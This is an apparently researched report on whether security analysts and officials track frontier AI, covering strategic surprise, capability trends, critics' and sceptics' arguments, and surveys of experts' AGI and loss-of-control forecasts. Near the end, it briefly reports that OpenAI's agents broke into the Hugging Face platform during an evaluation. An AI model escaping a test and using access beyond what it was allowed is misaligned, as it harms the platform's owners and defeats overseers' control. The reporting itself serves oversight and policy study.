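# Are National Security Analysts Tracking Frontier AI? Expert Forecasting and Strategic Surprise

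## What would it mean for security analysts to track frontier AI?

Security analysts study dangers to a country so that its government can prepare for them. They have traditionally studied foreign armies, weapons programmes, terrorist groups and unstable regimes, and their subjects now include frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including unreleased ones. To track it, analysts would need to know roughly what those models can do, form a view of what comes next and who will have it, and report that view to decision-makers.

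### The analysts and their readers

Several professions assess national security threats. Intelligence analysts do so for agencies such as the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in communications and codes. Defence officials, diplomats and military officers also assess threats, usually alongside other duties. Outside government, the work is done at think tanks, such as RAND and the Hoover Institution, and by university scholars of international relations. All of these people can be called "security experts", but they have access to different information. Professors cannot read intercepted messages, and intelligence analysts may rarely meet the people who build AI, so a survey of professors is weak evidence about what CIA analysts are tracking.

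An analyst inside an agency gathers secret and public material, writes an assessment and defends it to colleagues and managers before it goes to the officials who decide what to do. On large questions, several agencies may agree on a joint text, which in the United States can be a National Intelligence Estimate. Outside experts can reach officials more directly, through papers, private briefings or testimony to a legislature.

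Davis (2002), in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, a paper for the agency's centre for the study of analysis, described problems among both analysts and officials. Analysts who have agreed on and repeated a judgment often struggle to give contrary evidence enough weight. Officials dislike costly or unpopular countermeasures, and they have a good reason to hesitate, since money and attention spent on a threat that never arrives are unavailable for one that does.

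### Frontier AI and AGI in December 2026

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, though the details of the definition are unsettled. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI would have human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks, which leaves open how many tasks and which humans. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence law, Congress ordered the Pentagon to study technologies that could enable AGI but did not define the term. So if one forecaster expects AGI in 2028 and another in 2040, they may disagree about how soon AI will reach a given level of ability, or only about what "AGI" means. US agencies have recently added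 their own label, "SI" for Super Intelligence, which they used in a statement of December 2, 2026, as The Rupture Brief noted in *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

The best public models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has warned since May 2026 on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours of human work. AI has also solved famous open problems in mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. The leading developers also use internal models that are stronger than the public ones. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that these models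 speed up their work about twelvefold, according to the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. But AI's abilities are uneven. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Strategic surprise and strategic warning

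A strategic surprise is a development that overturns a government's planning assumptions and forces a major response. Pearl Harbor and the attacks of September 11 are the usual examples. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), a Hoover Institution paper, draws criteria from past cases. One is who is behind the development, so a rival's new weapon may count even if the United States had the same weapon first. The development must also be deeply disruptive in at least one domain, warrant a major response, and surprise a decision maker responsible for the policy in question.

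Under that last criterion, a minister can suffer a strategic surprise that specialists saw coming for years. Langan Riekhof and Lin concede that the criterion about response makes the label somewhat discretionary, because policymakers' reaction helps determine whether a surprise counts as strategic. A government that dismissed an important change could therefore claim that it had suffered no strategic surprise, at least until the consequences affected it.

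Strategic warning is a judgment given to decision makers early enough for them to prepare for a serious development. Davis says analysts must perceive the change in time and communicate it well enough that officials reconsider how ready the country is. Tactical warning concerns when, where and how a particular attack will happen. A warning that a specific group will use an AI model to attack the power grid next week would be tactical, while a warning that many groups will be able to do so within two years would be strategic.

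If analysts issue a strategic warning before they have hard evidence, officials may not believe them, but if they wait, it may be too late to prepare. Davis reports a standard from a 1996 working group on intelligence reform that eases this trade-off a little. The group would judge a warning system by whether the country was at an appropriate level of readiness, even if the particular incident came as a surprise. By that standard, a government could misjudge the date of an AI breakthrough by a year and still do well if it had a plan.

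### Six ways for a technology to surprise

A strategic technological surprise is a strategic surprise caused by a technology's emergence, timing, application, spread or effects, whether or not an enemy intended it. Langan Riekhof and Lin divide these surprises into six categories that follow the stages of a technology's life, and they note that a real case may fall into more than one.

*Emergence*, the rarest, occurs when a breakthrough overturns accepted science, as cold fusion would have done if it had worked. The cryptography findings are probably the closest AI example, since the weaknesses are in mathematics that people were relying on.

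A *timing* surprise is a development that people expected, but later. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, at least five years ahead of American intelligence estimates. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a smaller example from AI, in which Cotra expected progress but not so soon. In January 2026, the best model that METR had measured could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a person around five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. A model released within weeks was measured at about 12 hours, and by early March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. The new measurement was very noisy, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and no government had to respond to it.

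*New application* means using a tool for a purpose its designers did not intend. Soldiers in Ukraine did this when they dropped grenades from hobby drones. With AI, this is still mostly a worry. Mitre described a "malicious mentor", a general-purpose model that explains the steps towards building a dangerous weapon to a non-expert. He added that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building one.

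*Diffusion* surprises analysts when a technology spreads faster or more widely than they expected. Most American households didn't have electric light until almost 70 years after Edison's bulb, whereas large language models, the technology behind chatbots, spread around the world in a few years. Washington's shock over the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025 also fits here if the mistake was misjudging who could build advanced AI.

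*Delayed effects* appear long after the invention, often in a different field, as with asbestos and cancer. Any examples for AI are still speculative. Mitre suggests that military balances could shift slowly as armed forces adopt AI at scale, such as the balance between forces that hide and forces that search for them.

*Combined effects* depend on several developments at once, and Langan Riekhof and Lin consider them the hardest to forecast. The internet, for example, reached ordinary people only once they had personal computers and, later, smartphones. In AI, the obvious example is using AI to do AI research. Cotra reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the twelve months before. METR thinks AI automation is probably most of the reason the faster pace has lasted. An analyst who forecast chips, coding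 tools and research staffing separately could get each roughly right and still miss their combined effect.

Langan Riekhof and Lin think that new technologies are now less likely to surprise anyone when they emerge, because so much innovation happens in the open, and that unplanned uses and long-run effects are the greater danger. This seems right for much of technology but is less convincing for frontier AI, where companies keep much of their most advanced work private and where the cryptography findings came from models that outsiders could not have tried.

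### What an analyst could follow

"AI progress" is too loose a thing to watch. It breaks down into quantities, some much easier to see than others.

- **Capability.** The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on most of its software tasks, runs AI models on the same tasks, and fits a curve to each model's chance of success as the tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to one half. A ten-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for ten hours, or that it could replace an employee for ten hours, because METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. The research group Epoch AI takes another approach in its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Measurement is becoming a problem in itself: Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving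 rapidly*, warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow.
- **Cost.** An ability that only a rich state can afford to use poses a different problem from one that anybody can rent. Falling costs are one reason that small states and individuals can now produce strategic effects, as Langan Riekhof and Lin point out.
- **Computing power.** Developers need large numbers of specialised chips to train and run models, and Epoch AI publishes data on data centres and on who owns the chips. Counting chips gives only part of the answer. Cotra treats capability as the product of two factors, the computing power that goes into training and the "compute multipliers" that researchers gain from better algorithms. An analyst with a perfect count of a rival's chips would still know only the first.
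- **Spread to other actors.** This covers which other states, companies and groups have comparable models, and how far behind the rest are. Scientific papers, patents and commercial activity give early evidence.
- **Military and intelligence use.** The history of military innovation suggests to Mitre that adopting a technology well matters more than achieving the breakthrough first. Much of the evidence is secret, so intelligence agencies ought to have an advantage over everyone else here.
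- **Developers' internal progress.** This is the hardest to see from outside. METR had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), yet Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers get the main conclusions and few of the grounds for them.

### Tracking AI and using it

Official statements on AI and national security are often about agencies using AI in their own work. An agency could do this very well and still have no idea what the models of 2028 will be able to do. In June 2026, President Trump directed US intelligence agencies to buy AI faster and work more with commercial suppliers. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) described the reorganisations that followed. The NSA planned a new centre for AI. The CIA renamed its digital directorate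 and opened an office to deal with companies, and its director spoke of getting the best AI tools to his staff.

Legislation has the same slant. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defence act for fiscal 2026, many of them meant to speed up adoption. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602 ("Artificial intelligence development and usage by intelligence community")* (2025), Congress required the intelligence agencies to track how well their own AI performed. Section 1535, which leaves AGI undefined, comes closer to tracking frontier AI. It directs senior Pentagon officials to analyse the forecast trajectory of advanced models and any pursuit of AGI by adversaries, but also to plan the Pentagon's own adoption.

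Mitre told the senators that the government had three separate tasks: to understand the current state of the technology, to look for uses of it, and to prepare for contingencies such as a Chinese lead or a loss of control over an AI system. He thought the first was difficult because the government does not develop the technology. Using AI helps somewhat with tracking it, since an analyst who works with a model every day learns what it does well and where it fails. But that experience is limited to the products the analyst has tried, and from it the analyst learns little about unreleased models, a rival's models or next year's models.

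### Noticing, judging and acting

Suppose a damp patch appears on a bedroom ceiling. The owner may never notice it. She may notice it but blame old paint and expect no trouble for years. Or she may correctly conclude that a pipe is leaking and the plaster will not last the winter, but put off calling a plumber because of the expense. The ceiling collapses in all three cases, and a neighbour who saw only the rubble could not tell which mistake she had made.

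Warning can fail at the same three stages: noticing the evidence, judging what it implies and when, and acting on that judgment. A defence ministry whose staff have never heard of time horizons has failed to notice. If they know the figures and expect progress to stall, they have made a judgment, and it might be a good one. If they expect rapid progress but change no plan or budget, they have failed to act, and more information about AI will not help them much.

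The stages can blur when analysts warn officials. Langan Riekhof and Lin list reasons why leaders who have received a warning are still surprised: it came too early, the event seemed improbable, they were occupied with more immediate threats, or the warning did not suit their agenda. A leader who accepts the warning but turns back to this week's crisis has failed to act, whereas one who thinks the event improbable has made their own judgment of the evidence, perhaps a bad one.

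## What is the charge against defence experts, and how do its critics answer?

The charge is that the people who advise governments on defence and foreign policy expect too little from AI, or expect it too late, and that their countries will be unprepared as a result. Its supporters rarely set out every step. Written as an argument, it has four premises:

1. AI capability follows trends that people can measure and project.
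2. Security experts expect less than those trends imply, or expect it later.
3. This gap comes from habits of the profession.
4. Being late to prepare costs more than being early.

Anyone who accepts all four should think that security experts ought to raise their expectations and governments ought to start preparing before their advisers feel sure.

The argument is much weaker without the premise about habits. Security experts have watched armed forces take decades to absorb new equipment. If that experience is why they expect slow change, they may know something that people who study AI trends do not, and the gap would be no reason for them to change their minds.

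### What would settle it?

The claim about trends is the easiest to test. A forecaster publishes a projection of a measure such as METR's time horizon, and a year later anyone can compare it with the result. Repeated accurate projections would support the claim. A long plateau would refute it, and so would a measure that kept rising while models got no better at anything a defence ministry cares about. A sudden speed-up weakens both sides' cases. Cotra's forecast for 2026 was too low, which counts against people who expected a slowdown, but it also means the trend was harder to project than it looked.

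To find out whether security experts lag behind the trends, researchers would have to ask them and trend forecasters the same questions, with set dates and clear outcomes. "When will AGI arrive?" is a poor question here because AGI is so loosely defined. If the two groups gave similar answers to well-defined questions, this part of the charge would fail.

One way to test the claim about habits is to compare defence experts with AI researchers who have no connection to defence. If both groups make the same mistake, the habits of the security profession are probably not the cause. This was a real difficulty for the charge in 2024. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), an essay for the website Lawfare, cited a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance of automating work like their own by 2060, and of automating all labour only in the 2100s. An intelligence analyst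 who expected the same agreed with the AI researchers surveyed. Another test would be to show analysts the trend data and ask for their forecasts again. If their forecasts changed, they had lacked information. If they understood the data and kept their forecasts, they had either habit or a good reason for doing so, and it would take further questioning to find out which.

Whether preparing too late is worse than preparing too early depends on the preparation. Fixing vulnerable software early costs money but is useful even if AI progress stalls. A crash military programme against a system that never appears could waste a fortune and alarm a rival into starting its own. The premise that lateness is worse is stronger for preparations that take years and can't be rushed, and weaker where governments could catch up quickly or early action would itself cause harm.

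### Where the charge came from

Much of the debate goes back to June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay on the arrival of AGI. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" because of three trends. The computing power used in training was growing a little more than threefold a year, or about half an order of magnitude. Algorithms were becoming more efficient at about the same rate. Developers were also "unhobbling" their models, for instance by giving them tools or getting them to work through a problem in steps. Together, computing power and algorithms gave roughly a tenfold gain each year, or ten thousandfold over four years, before counting any unhobbling.

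He then had to translate that number into abilities. He compared GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to a preschooler and GPT-4, which came four years later, to a smart high-school student. He thought another jump of the same size would produce something like a top graduate student or better, able to do AI research. This is the weakest step, because people had measured the growth in computing power but not the models' abilities in school years. As Kannegieter pointed out, GPT-4 was better than most teenagers at some tasks, such as writing a grocery list in iambic pentameter, but it also made mistakes that few teenagers would, such as inventing court cases for legal briefs.

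Aschenbrenner made the military part of the argument in a chapter called *The Free World Must Prevail*. He used the Gulf War to show how decisive a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can be. An American-led coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in a ground war of 100 hours, losing 31 tanks while the Iraqis lost more than 3,000. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, could be just as decisive, because automated scientists would do decades of military research in that time. The side in the lead might even be able to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy could use them.

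He estimated that perhaps a few hundred people understood what was coming, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs. But he predicted that leaps in capability would alert both the American and Chinese governments, and in a later chapter, *The Project*, he forecast some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. On his account, officials recognise what is happening a few years late, and the damage occurs in the meantime, mainly because the labs' poor security lets China steal the algorithms on which the American lead depends.

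Kannegieter noted that Aschenbrenner was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis. This doesn't affect whether the trends are real, but it is a reason to check his figures.

### Failing to notice and failing to act

Later critics mostly agree with Aschenbrenner that governments are unprepared, but they place the failure at different stages.

Mark Beall, a former director of AI policy at the Pentagon, comes closest to saying that experts have not noticed. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk to AI researchers, Beall (2025) said that many in Washington "are simply unaware of or discount the possibility" that AGI could come soon. He partly blamed his audience, because some people worried about AI had thought it dangerous to discuss AGI with the government, in case officials decided to speed it up. If he is right, some of Washington's ignorance came from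 their silence and had little to do with the security profession's habits.

Beall then compared AGI with September 11 and Pearl Harbor, which he regards as failures of imagination that happened even though the data and technical expertise were available. He also described meeting legislators, officials and people from industry who were aware of the issue but told him it was too late to do anything.

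*Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, adds ridicule to the list of causes, saying that until recently strategists and foreign policy specialists could laugh at AI futurists. Ridicule would certainly stop people from looking. But this is one writer's impression, and the article also notes that a few years ago hardly anyone in Silicon Valley took the security threat from AGI seriously either.

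Richard Danzig, who was Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton, makes the best case that the trouble lies in acting. In an interview of July 2025, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he said that the Pentagon was well aware of AI and needed no wake-up call. "What they need to do is to get out of bed." He had several habits in mind:

- **Old divisions of labour.** The Army concentrates on land, the Navy on the sea and the Air Force on the air. No service concentrates on cyber operations, so they get too little weight when the Pentagon divides up money and promotions.
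- **Waiting for something perfect.** In the 1990s, when Danzig pressed for vaccinating some troops against anthrax, members of the Joint Staff wanted to hold out for a vaccine against every biological threat. A Nobel laureate had to tell them that this was a fantasy. Danzig sees the same thing in officials who put off work on today's AI because AGI will change everything anyway.
- **New tools for old jobs.** When personal computers appeared, his law firm thought they would be great for word processing. The armed forces, similarly, think of AI as a way to help the pilot or the analyst do what they already do.
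- **No competitors.** A company that fails to adapt goes out of business, but nobody is founding rival navies.

Danzig's interviewer Teddy Collins, who had worked at the AI company DeepMind and then in the Biden White House, said defence and intelligence officials would assure him that they completely understood how big AI was going to be. They would then give an example, such as a process that AI might speed up by 30 percent within 18 months. If Collins is right, these officials knew AI was important but underestimated its effects, and a survey that asked only whether AI was important would not have detected the error.

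Danzig's charge differs from Aschenbrenner's, because Danzig doubts that AGI is a useful idea. He calls AI "spiky", meaning that it improves quickly at some things and slowly at others. One can believe that the Pentagon is dangerously slow without believing that past trends show AGI will arrive by any particular year.

Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, also make their case without a forecast. They argue that policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind September 11, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the worst forms those forces might take, and had to improvise. They expect AI to be more disruptive than these events. They say that nobody can be certain of its path, and that leaders should be ready to adapt their plans whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about the technology. Their argument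 requires little more than that current trends make such disruption a serious possibility. Mitre, a colleague at RAND, likewise told the Senate that AGI was plausible enough, and its consequences profound enough, for the security community to plan for it.

By May 2026, even former White House advisers on AI were complaining about inaction. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House, and Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House, wrote a *New York Times* article titled *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren’t Doing Nearly Enough* (Ball, 2026). They argued that the country had no strong plan and that "Washington lacks urgency". According to AI Law Wiki's summary (2026), they asked for tighter controls on chip exports and compulsory safety audits of frontier models. They also called the government "distracted and sclerotic", a complaint more about its capacity than about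 anyone's beliefs. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had made a related point six months earlier. CNAS (2025) found that technical expertise in advanced AI was still concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government was "playing catch-up". Government analysts who lack that expertise may miss developments through no fault of their profession.

### The officials who bet on AGI

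Some of the most senior people in Washington did take AGI seriously early on. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, key members of the Biden administration grew concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release in 2022, and policy circles adopted the ideas that it was close, would arrive suddenly and would give whoever got there first a lasting advantage. In Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, the political scientist Henry Farrell described this as a new Washington consensus and counted Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, among its believers. He quoted interviews by Graham Webster in which former officials said that fear of China reaching such a threshold first lay behind the restrictions on selling it advanced chips. The officials accepted lost exports and worse relations with Beijing as consequences.

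These people had noticed, judged and acted. Farrell thinks they judged badly, since he did not believe AGI was near. They were also political appointees, so their example shows little about what career analysts at the CIA or DIA expected. But it does rule out the broadest version of the charge, that nobody in national security was paying attention.

Members of Congress also spoke about AGI. *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a sceptical essay by two analysts published in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2025, collects examples, including Senator Richard Blumenthal's statement in 2024 that the latest prediction for AGI was one to three years. The essay argues that Washington was too excited about AGI, whereas Beall had complained four months earlier that Washington was unaware of it. Both can be right if they were talking to different people.

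### Europe's limited awareness

The most detailed version of the charge concerns Europe. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a study from RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) concluded that Europe has "limited strategic awareness of frontier AI progress". They define strategic awareness as institutions' ability to monitor frontier AI, and compare governments mainly by money, staff and legal powers.

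Britain does best. Its AI Security Institute started with £100 million, hired well-known researchers within months and has a team that tracks warning signs and briefs decision makers. Negele and colleagues estimate that at least 300 officials in the institute and its parent department work on AI awareness and policy. The European Union's AI Office began with €46 million, less than half as much, for a far larger jurisdiction. It can demand information from AI companies, a rare power, but it has no mandate for defence or national security because those belong to the member states. France has grouped existing bodies into a national institute that may work on security. Germany has AI units scattered across its ministries but no equivalent institute. The researchers think the remedy is mostly political will, because the experts exist but governments have not hired them.

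This is good evidence about capacity but weaker evidence about what European analysts believe, because the study did not ask them for forecasts and a larger office is not necessarily more accurate. European leaders had heard that AGI might be close. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in 2025 that when the EU agreed its current budget "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and that she now expected it the following year. If Negele and colleagues are right, Europe seems to have too few people in government who could tell her whether that was sensible.

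### How the sceptics' predictions have fared

The sceptics' case included claims about what AI could not do, or would not do soon. By December 2026, several of these claims had proved wrong.

Kannegieter's essay is the easiest to check because its claims are specific. He wrote that large language models "can't reason" and so would struggle with anything unlike their training data. GPT-4 got fewer than one in ten answers right in arithmetic with numbers of five digits or more. The best score on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles, was 43 percent in July 2024, against a human average of 84. In December 2024, the organisation that runs ARC announced that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 87.5 percent on one version of the test, at great expense per puzzle. Since then, AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, whose solutions were not in any training data. Models now do what Kannegieter said required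 reasoning, though philosophers can still argue about whether they are reasoning.

He also expected a shortage of data to slow progress, and cited an estimate that high-quality public text might run out by about 2028. That date hasn't arrived yet, but Negele and colleagues describe how developers have turned to training methods that rely on data AI systems generate and filter themselves, and METR's findings at Anthropic show progress speeding up.

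Kannegieter's point about hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, has held up better. Models still produced them often in late 2025, according to Negele and colleagues. He went further and argued that a model that sometimes makes things up could not be trusted to do AI research. But according to METR, AI automation is probably the main reason the speed-up at Anthropic has continued. In software and mathematics, a computer can check much of the work, so a model's errors are less of a problem than he supposed.

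Kannegieter's main conclusion, that "AGI by 2027" was too bullish, can't be settled for another year and depends on the definition of AGI. Models as uneven as today's would pass some definitions and fail others. He acknowledged that he had no inside information, and he relied on a statement by OpenAI's chief technology officer that its private models were not far ahead of its free ones. Because developers have stronger models internally, a sceptic who reasons from public products today is at a greater disadvantage than he was.

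*The Cost of the AGI Delusion* listed shallow reasoning, brittle generalisation and a lack of long-term memory among problems that had persisted since 2022. It said OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, looked like a normal advance. Negele and colleagues, writing a few months later, thought the model was on trend. They cited research suggesting that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about as large as the one before it, and that the many releases in between had hidden this. Progress in reasoning over the following year supported Negele and colleagues. The complaint about memory is harder to judge, and AI's abilities are still as uneven as both publications said.

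The boldest prediction came from Jon Lindsay, a scholar of technology and war at Georgia Tech. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Lindsay (2025) put the chances of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero". By AGI he meant a single system that exceeds people in every kind of thinking, and nothing that happened in 2026 shows he was wrong. But a forecast about such a demanding standard is of little use to a defence ministry. The AI models that found weaknesses in working cryptography were not AGI by Lindsay's standard, yet governments still had to respond, and an analyst who had read "approximately zero" as a reason to relax would have been unprepared in December.

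Some sceptics have not changed their minds. In September 2026, Newport still maintained in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build superintelligence. That may be true, but most of the dangers in this debate do not require superintelligence.

### Is AGI too vague to plan for?

The complaint that AGI is poorly defined does not depend on when it might arrive. Lindsay found definitions ranging from human-level intelligence to a new form of life. In the *Foreign Affairs* essay, the two analysts compared AGI to a race with no agreed finish line and quoted OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had called it "not a useful concept". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose argument the Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarised, say that AGI is not a clear or actionable threshold. Specialists who use the term have not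 agreed on a definition either. RAND and Perry World House commissioned the papers in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, whose editors let each contributor choose a definition.

This is a serious objection to plans that take effect "when AGI arrives", and to surveys that ask for its date. It is much weaker against a warning about a particular ability. Danzig himself warns that AI automates both finding and repairing software flaws, and that whoever first has this ability gains a large but temporary advantage. People can understand that warning, and check whether it is coming true, without a definition of AGI.

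Lindsay also distrusts alarm about AI because many people profit from it. AI companies need investment, and defence contractors can sell more if China seems about to win. He compares this to the earlier debate on cyber threats, in which talk of catastrophic attacks drew attention away from everyday espionage. A security expert who remembers that debate might discount claims about AI because of it. That would still be a habit of the profession, but it would have some justification.

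### Invention and adoption

Many sceptics think that power comes more from using a technology widely than from inventing it first. The *Foreign Affairs* essay gives the example of the combustion engine, which a German engineer invented in 1876. Cars took decades to become common, and the most prominent early leader was Ford, an American company whose great innovations were in production. On this view, the United States could build the world's best models and still fall behind a country that makes better use of ordinary ones. The two analysts cite industry surveys in which 88 percent of companies' AI pilot projects never reached production, and note that China aims for widespread use of AI in industry by 2027. Having the best model is also worth less if good ones are cheap and plentiful. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says that Chinese models come within a few percent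 of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price.

This argument does not depend on when AGI arrives. Even if it arrived tomorrow, armies would still need years to rewrite doctrine, retrain staff and replace equipment. If the argument is right, the security experts who follow frontier AI most closely could be paying too little attention to how quickly armies can adopt it.

The argument that adoption will be slow works well for economic growth and the overall strength of armed forces, but less well for dangers that a few users can create. A small team with a capable model can look for flaws in a power company's software without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt AI. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the RAND and Perry World House papers, thinks AGI's main threat to national security is of this kind, because it could help individuals and small groups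 make weapons of mass destruction. Strategic warning is largely about dangers that leave little time to respond, so slow adoption is only partly reassuring.

### The dangers of a race

The last objection is that the charge itself could do harm. Kannegieter worried that leaders who believe a contest is existential and nearly over can justify almost anything. He pointed to the red scares and to the domino theory, which helped lead the United States into Vietnam. Politicians have already used the race with China to argue against regulation. An essay in Lawfare quotes Senator Ted Cruz's advice to "outrace them in innovation" and not burden developers with European rules.

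Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, explains how this could end in violence. Even if AI can never make a disarming nuclear strike possible, a government that believes its rival is about to gain that ability may attack first. Fearon argues that such a strike probably is impossible against a well-prepared nuclear power, because the attacker could never rehearse it and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep vital systems off any network. If he is right, Aschenbrenner is wrong about the most frightening advantage that a short lead in AI could bring, however fast the models improve. Careless warnings would still be dangerous, though, because they could lead a government to attack out of a mistaken fear of its rival.

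The contributors disagree about whether speed itself is the problem. Miles Brundage forecasts that by 2027 AI will be able to do most economically valuable work done on a computer, and he thinks competition at this pace leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety. Sarah Kreps is more worried about a long period in which no state knows what its rivals have, and she thinks a faster and more open race might be safer.

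People can take AGI seriously without wanting to race for it. Beall and Aschenbrenner agree that Washington is late, but they want it to do very different things. Beall wants export controls and much faster military adoption, but he also told his audience that the United States probably needs a "grand bargain" with China, because the race to AGI could be survived but not won. Aschenbrenner thought such a treaty fanciful.

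Another CNAS article, *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (The Dispatch, 2025), argues that nobody knows how to define AGI, whether it is possible or whether people could control it, and that policymakers should take precautions against the worst outcomes anyway. Chorev and Predd recommend something close to this, and a government could follow the advice without deciding whether its analysts' forecasts are too slow. But to decide how much to spend on the precautions, it would still need some idea of how likely the danger is and how soon it might come.

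## What do security experts say they expect from AI?

Between November 2025 and July 2026, three surveys asked security and foreign policy experts about the future of AI. Two asked about AGI, and most respondents in both expected it within about ten years. A panel of AI experts, answering a differently worded question in spring 2026, expected it around 2050. By these figures, security experts expect AGI sooner than AI experts do, but the surveys used different definitions and sampled unusual groups of people.

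### A survey of 111 practitioners

The most detailed survey comes from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports responses from 111 people, collected between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of these, 87 percent worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and senior White House staff. The survey had more than 70 questions, and respondents received $150 for completing it.

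The survey defined an "AGI-like" system as future AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that such a system would exist. The median year for a 50 percent chance was 2032. For that same probability, 63 percent of respondents gave 2032 or earlier, and 80 percent gave 2035 or earlier.

These percentages count people, so "80 percent by 2035" means that 80 percent of respondents named 2035 or earlier as their middle year, not that anyone thought AGI was 80 percent likely by then. Someone who named 2035 saw an even chance that it would take longer. The median respondent was 90 percent confident of AGI by 2040, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey.

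Respondents expected AI that significantly surpasses people in all domains to follow soon afterwards. Their median date was 2038, though twenty of them said this would never happen. They were split on whether reliable warning signs would precede AGI, with 39 percent confident and 39 percent sceptical.

About one in six respondents gave dates in an impossible order. Seventeen made errors such as putting their 10 percent year after their 50 percent year, and two more had all three dates backwards. They may only have misunderstood the form, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues kept their middle years. But these errors suggest that some of these people rarely express their expectations as probabilities, and small differences in the results should not carry much weight.

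### The chance of losing control

Respondents also estimated the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33 percent, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 15 to 75 percent. Eighty-seven percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or higher.

IST's press release misreported this result by saying that "33% expected that scenario to occur". The 33 percent was the median probability respondents gave, not the share who expected the scenario. At least a quarter of respondents gave a probability of 75 percent or more, and at least half gave 33 percent or less. The survey's lead author went further at the launch event. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes her as saying that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human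 control, but the typical respondent thought it probably would not. The news site Nextgov was more careful and presented the estimates as probabilities in the headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*.

It is also unclear what respondents thought they were forecasting. The survey report describes AI operating "outside human control", while the press release adds "with no way to regain it". An AI agent that escaped from a test and operated on the internet for a weekend would fit the first description but not the second. On July 21, six days after the survey closed, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had done something like this, breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. The answers clustered towards the high and low ends, which could mean that respondents disagreed about the danger or that they had different events in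 mind.

Another much-quoted figure is that 61 percent of those who gave definite answers to two questions put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. One question asked how likely a catastrophe was, defined as the death of more than 10 million people before 2050, and 26 percent of respondents thought the chance was at least 10 percent. The other asked how much of this risk society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. Only 56 people gave definite answers to both, so the 61 percent represents 34 people, fewer than a third of the sample. Nine of the 34 chose the same range for both questions.

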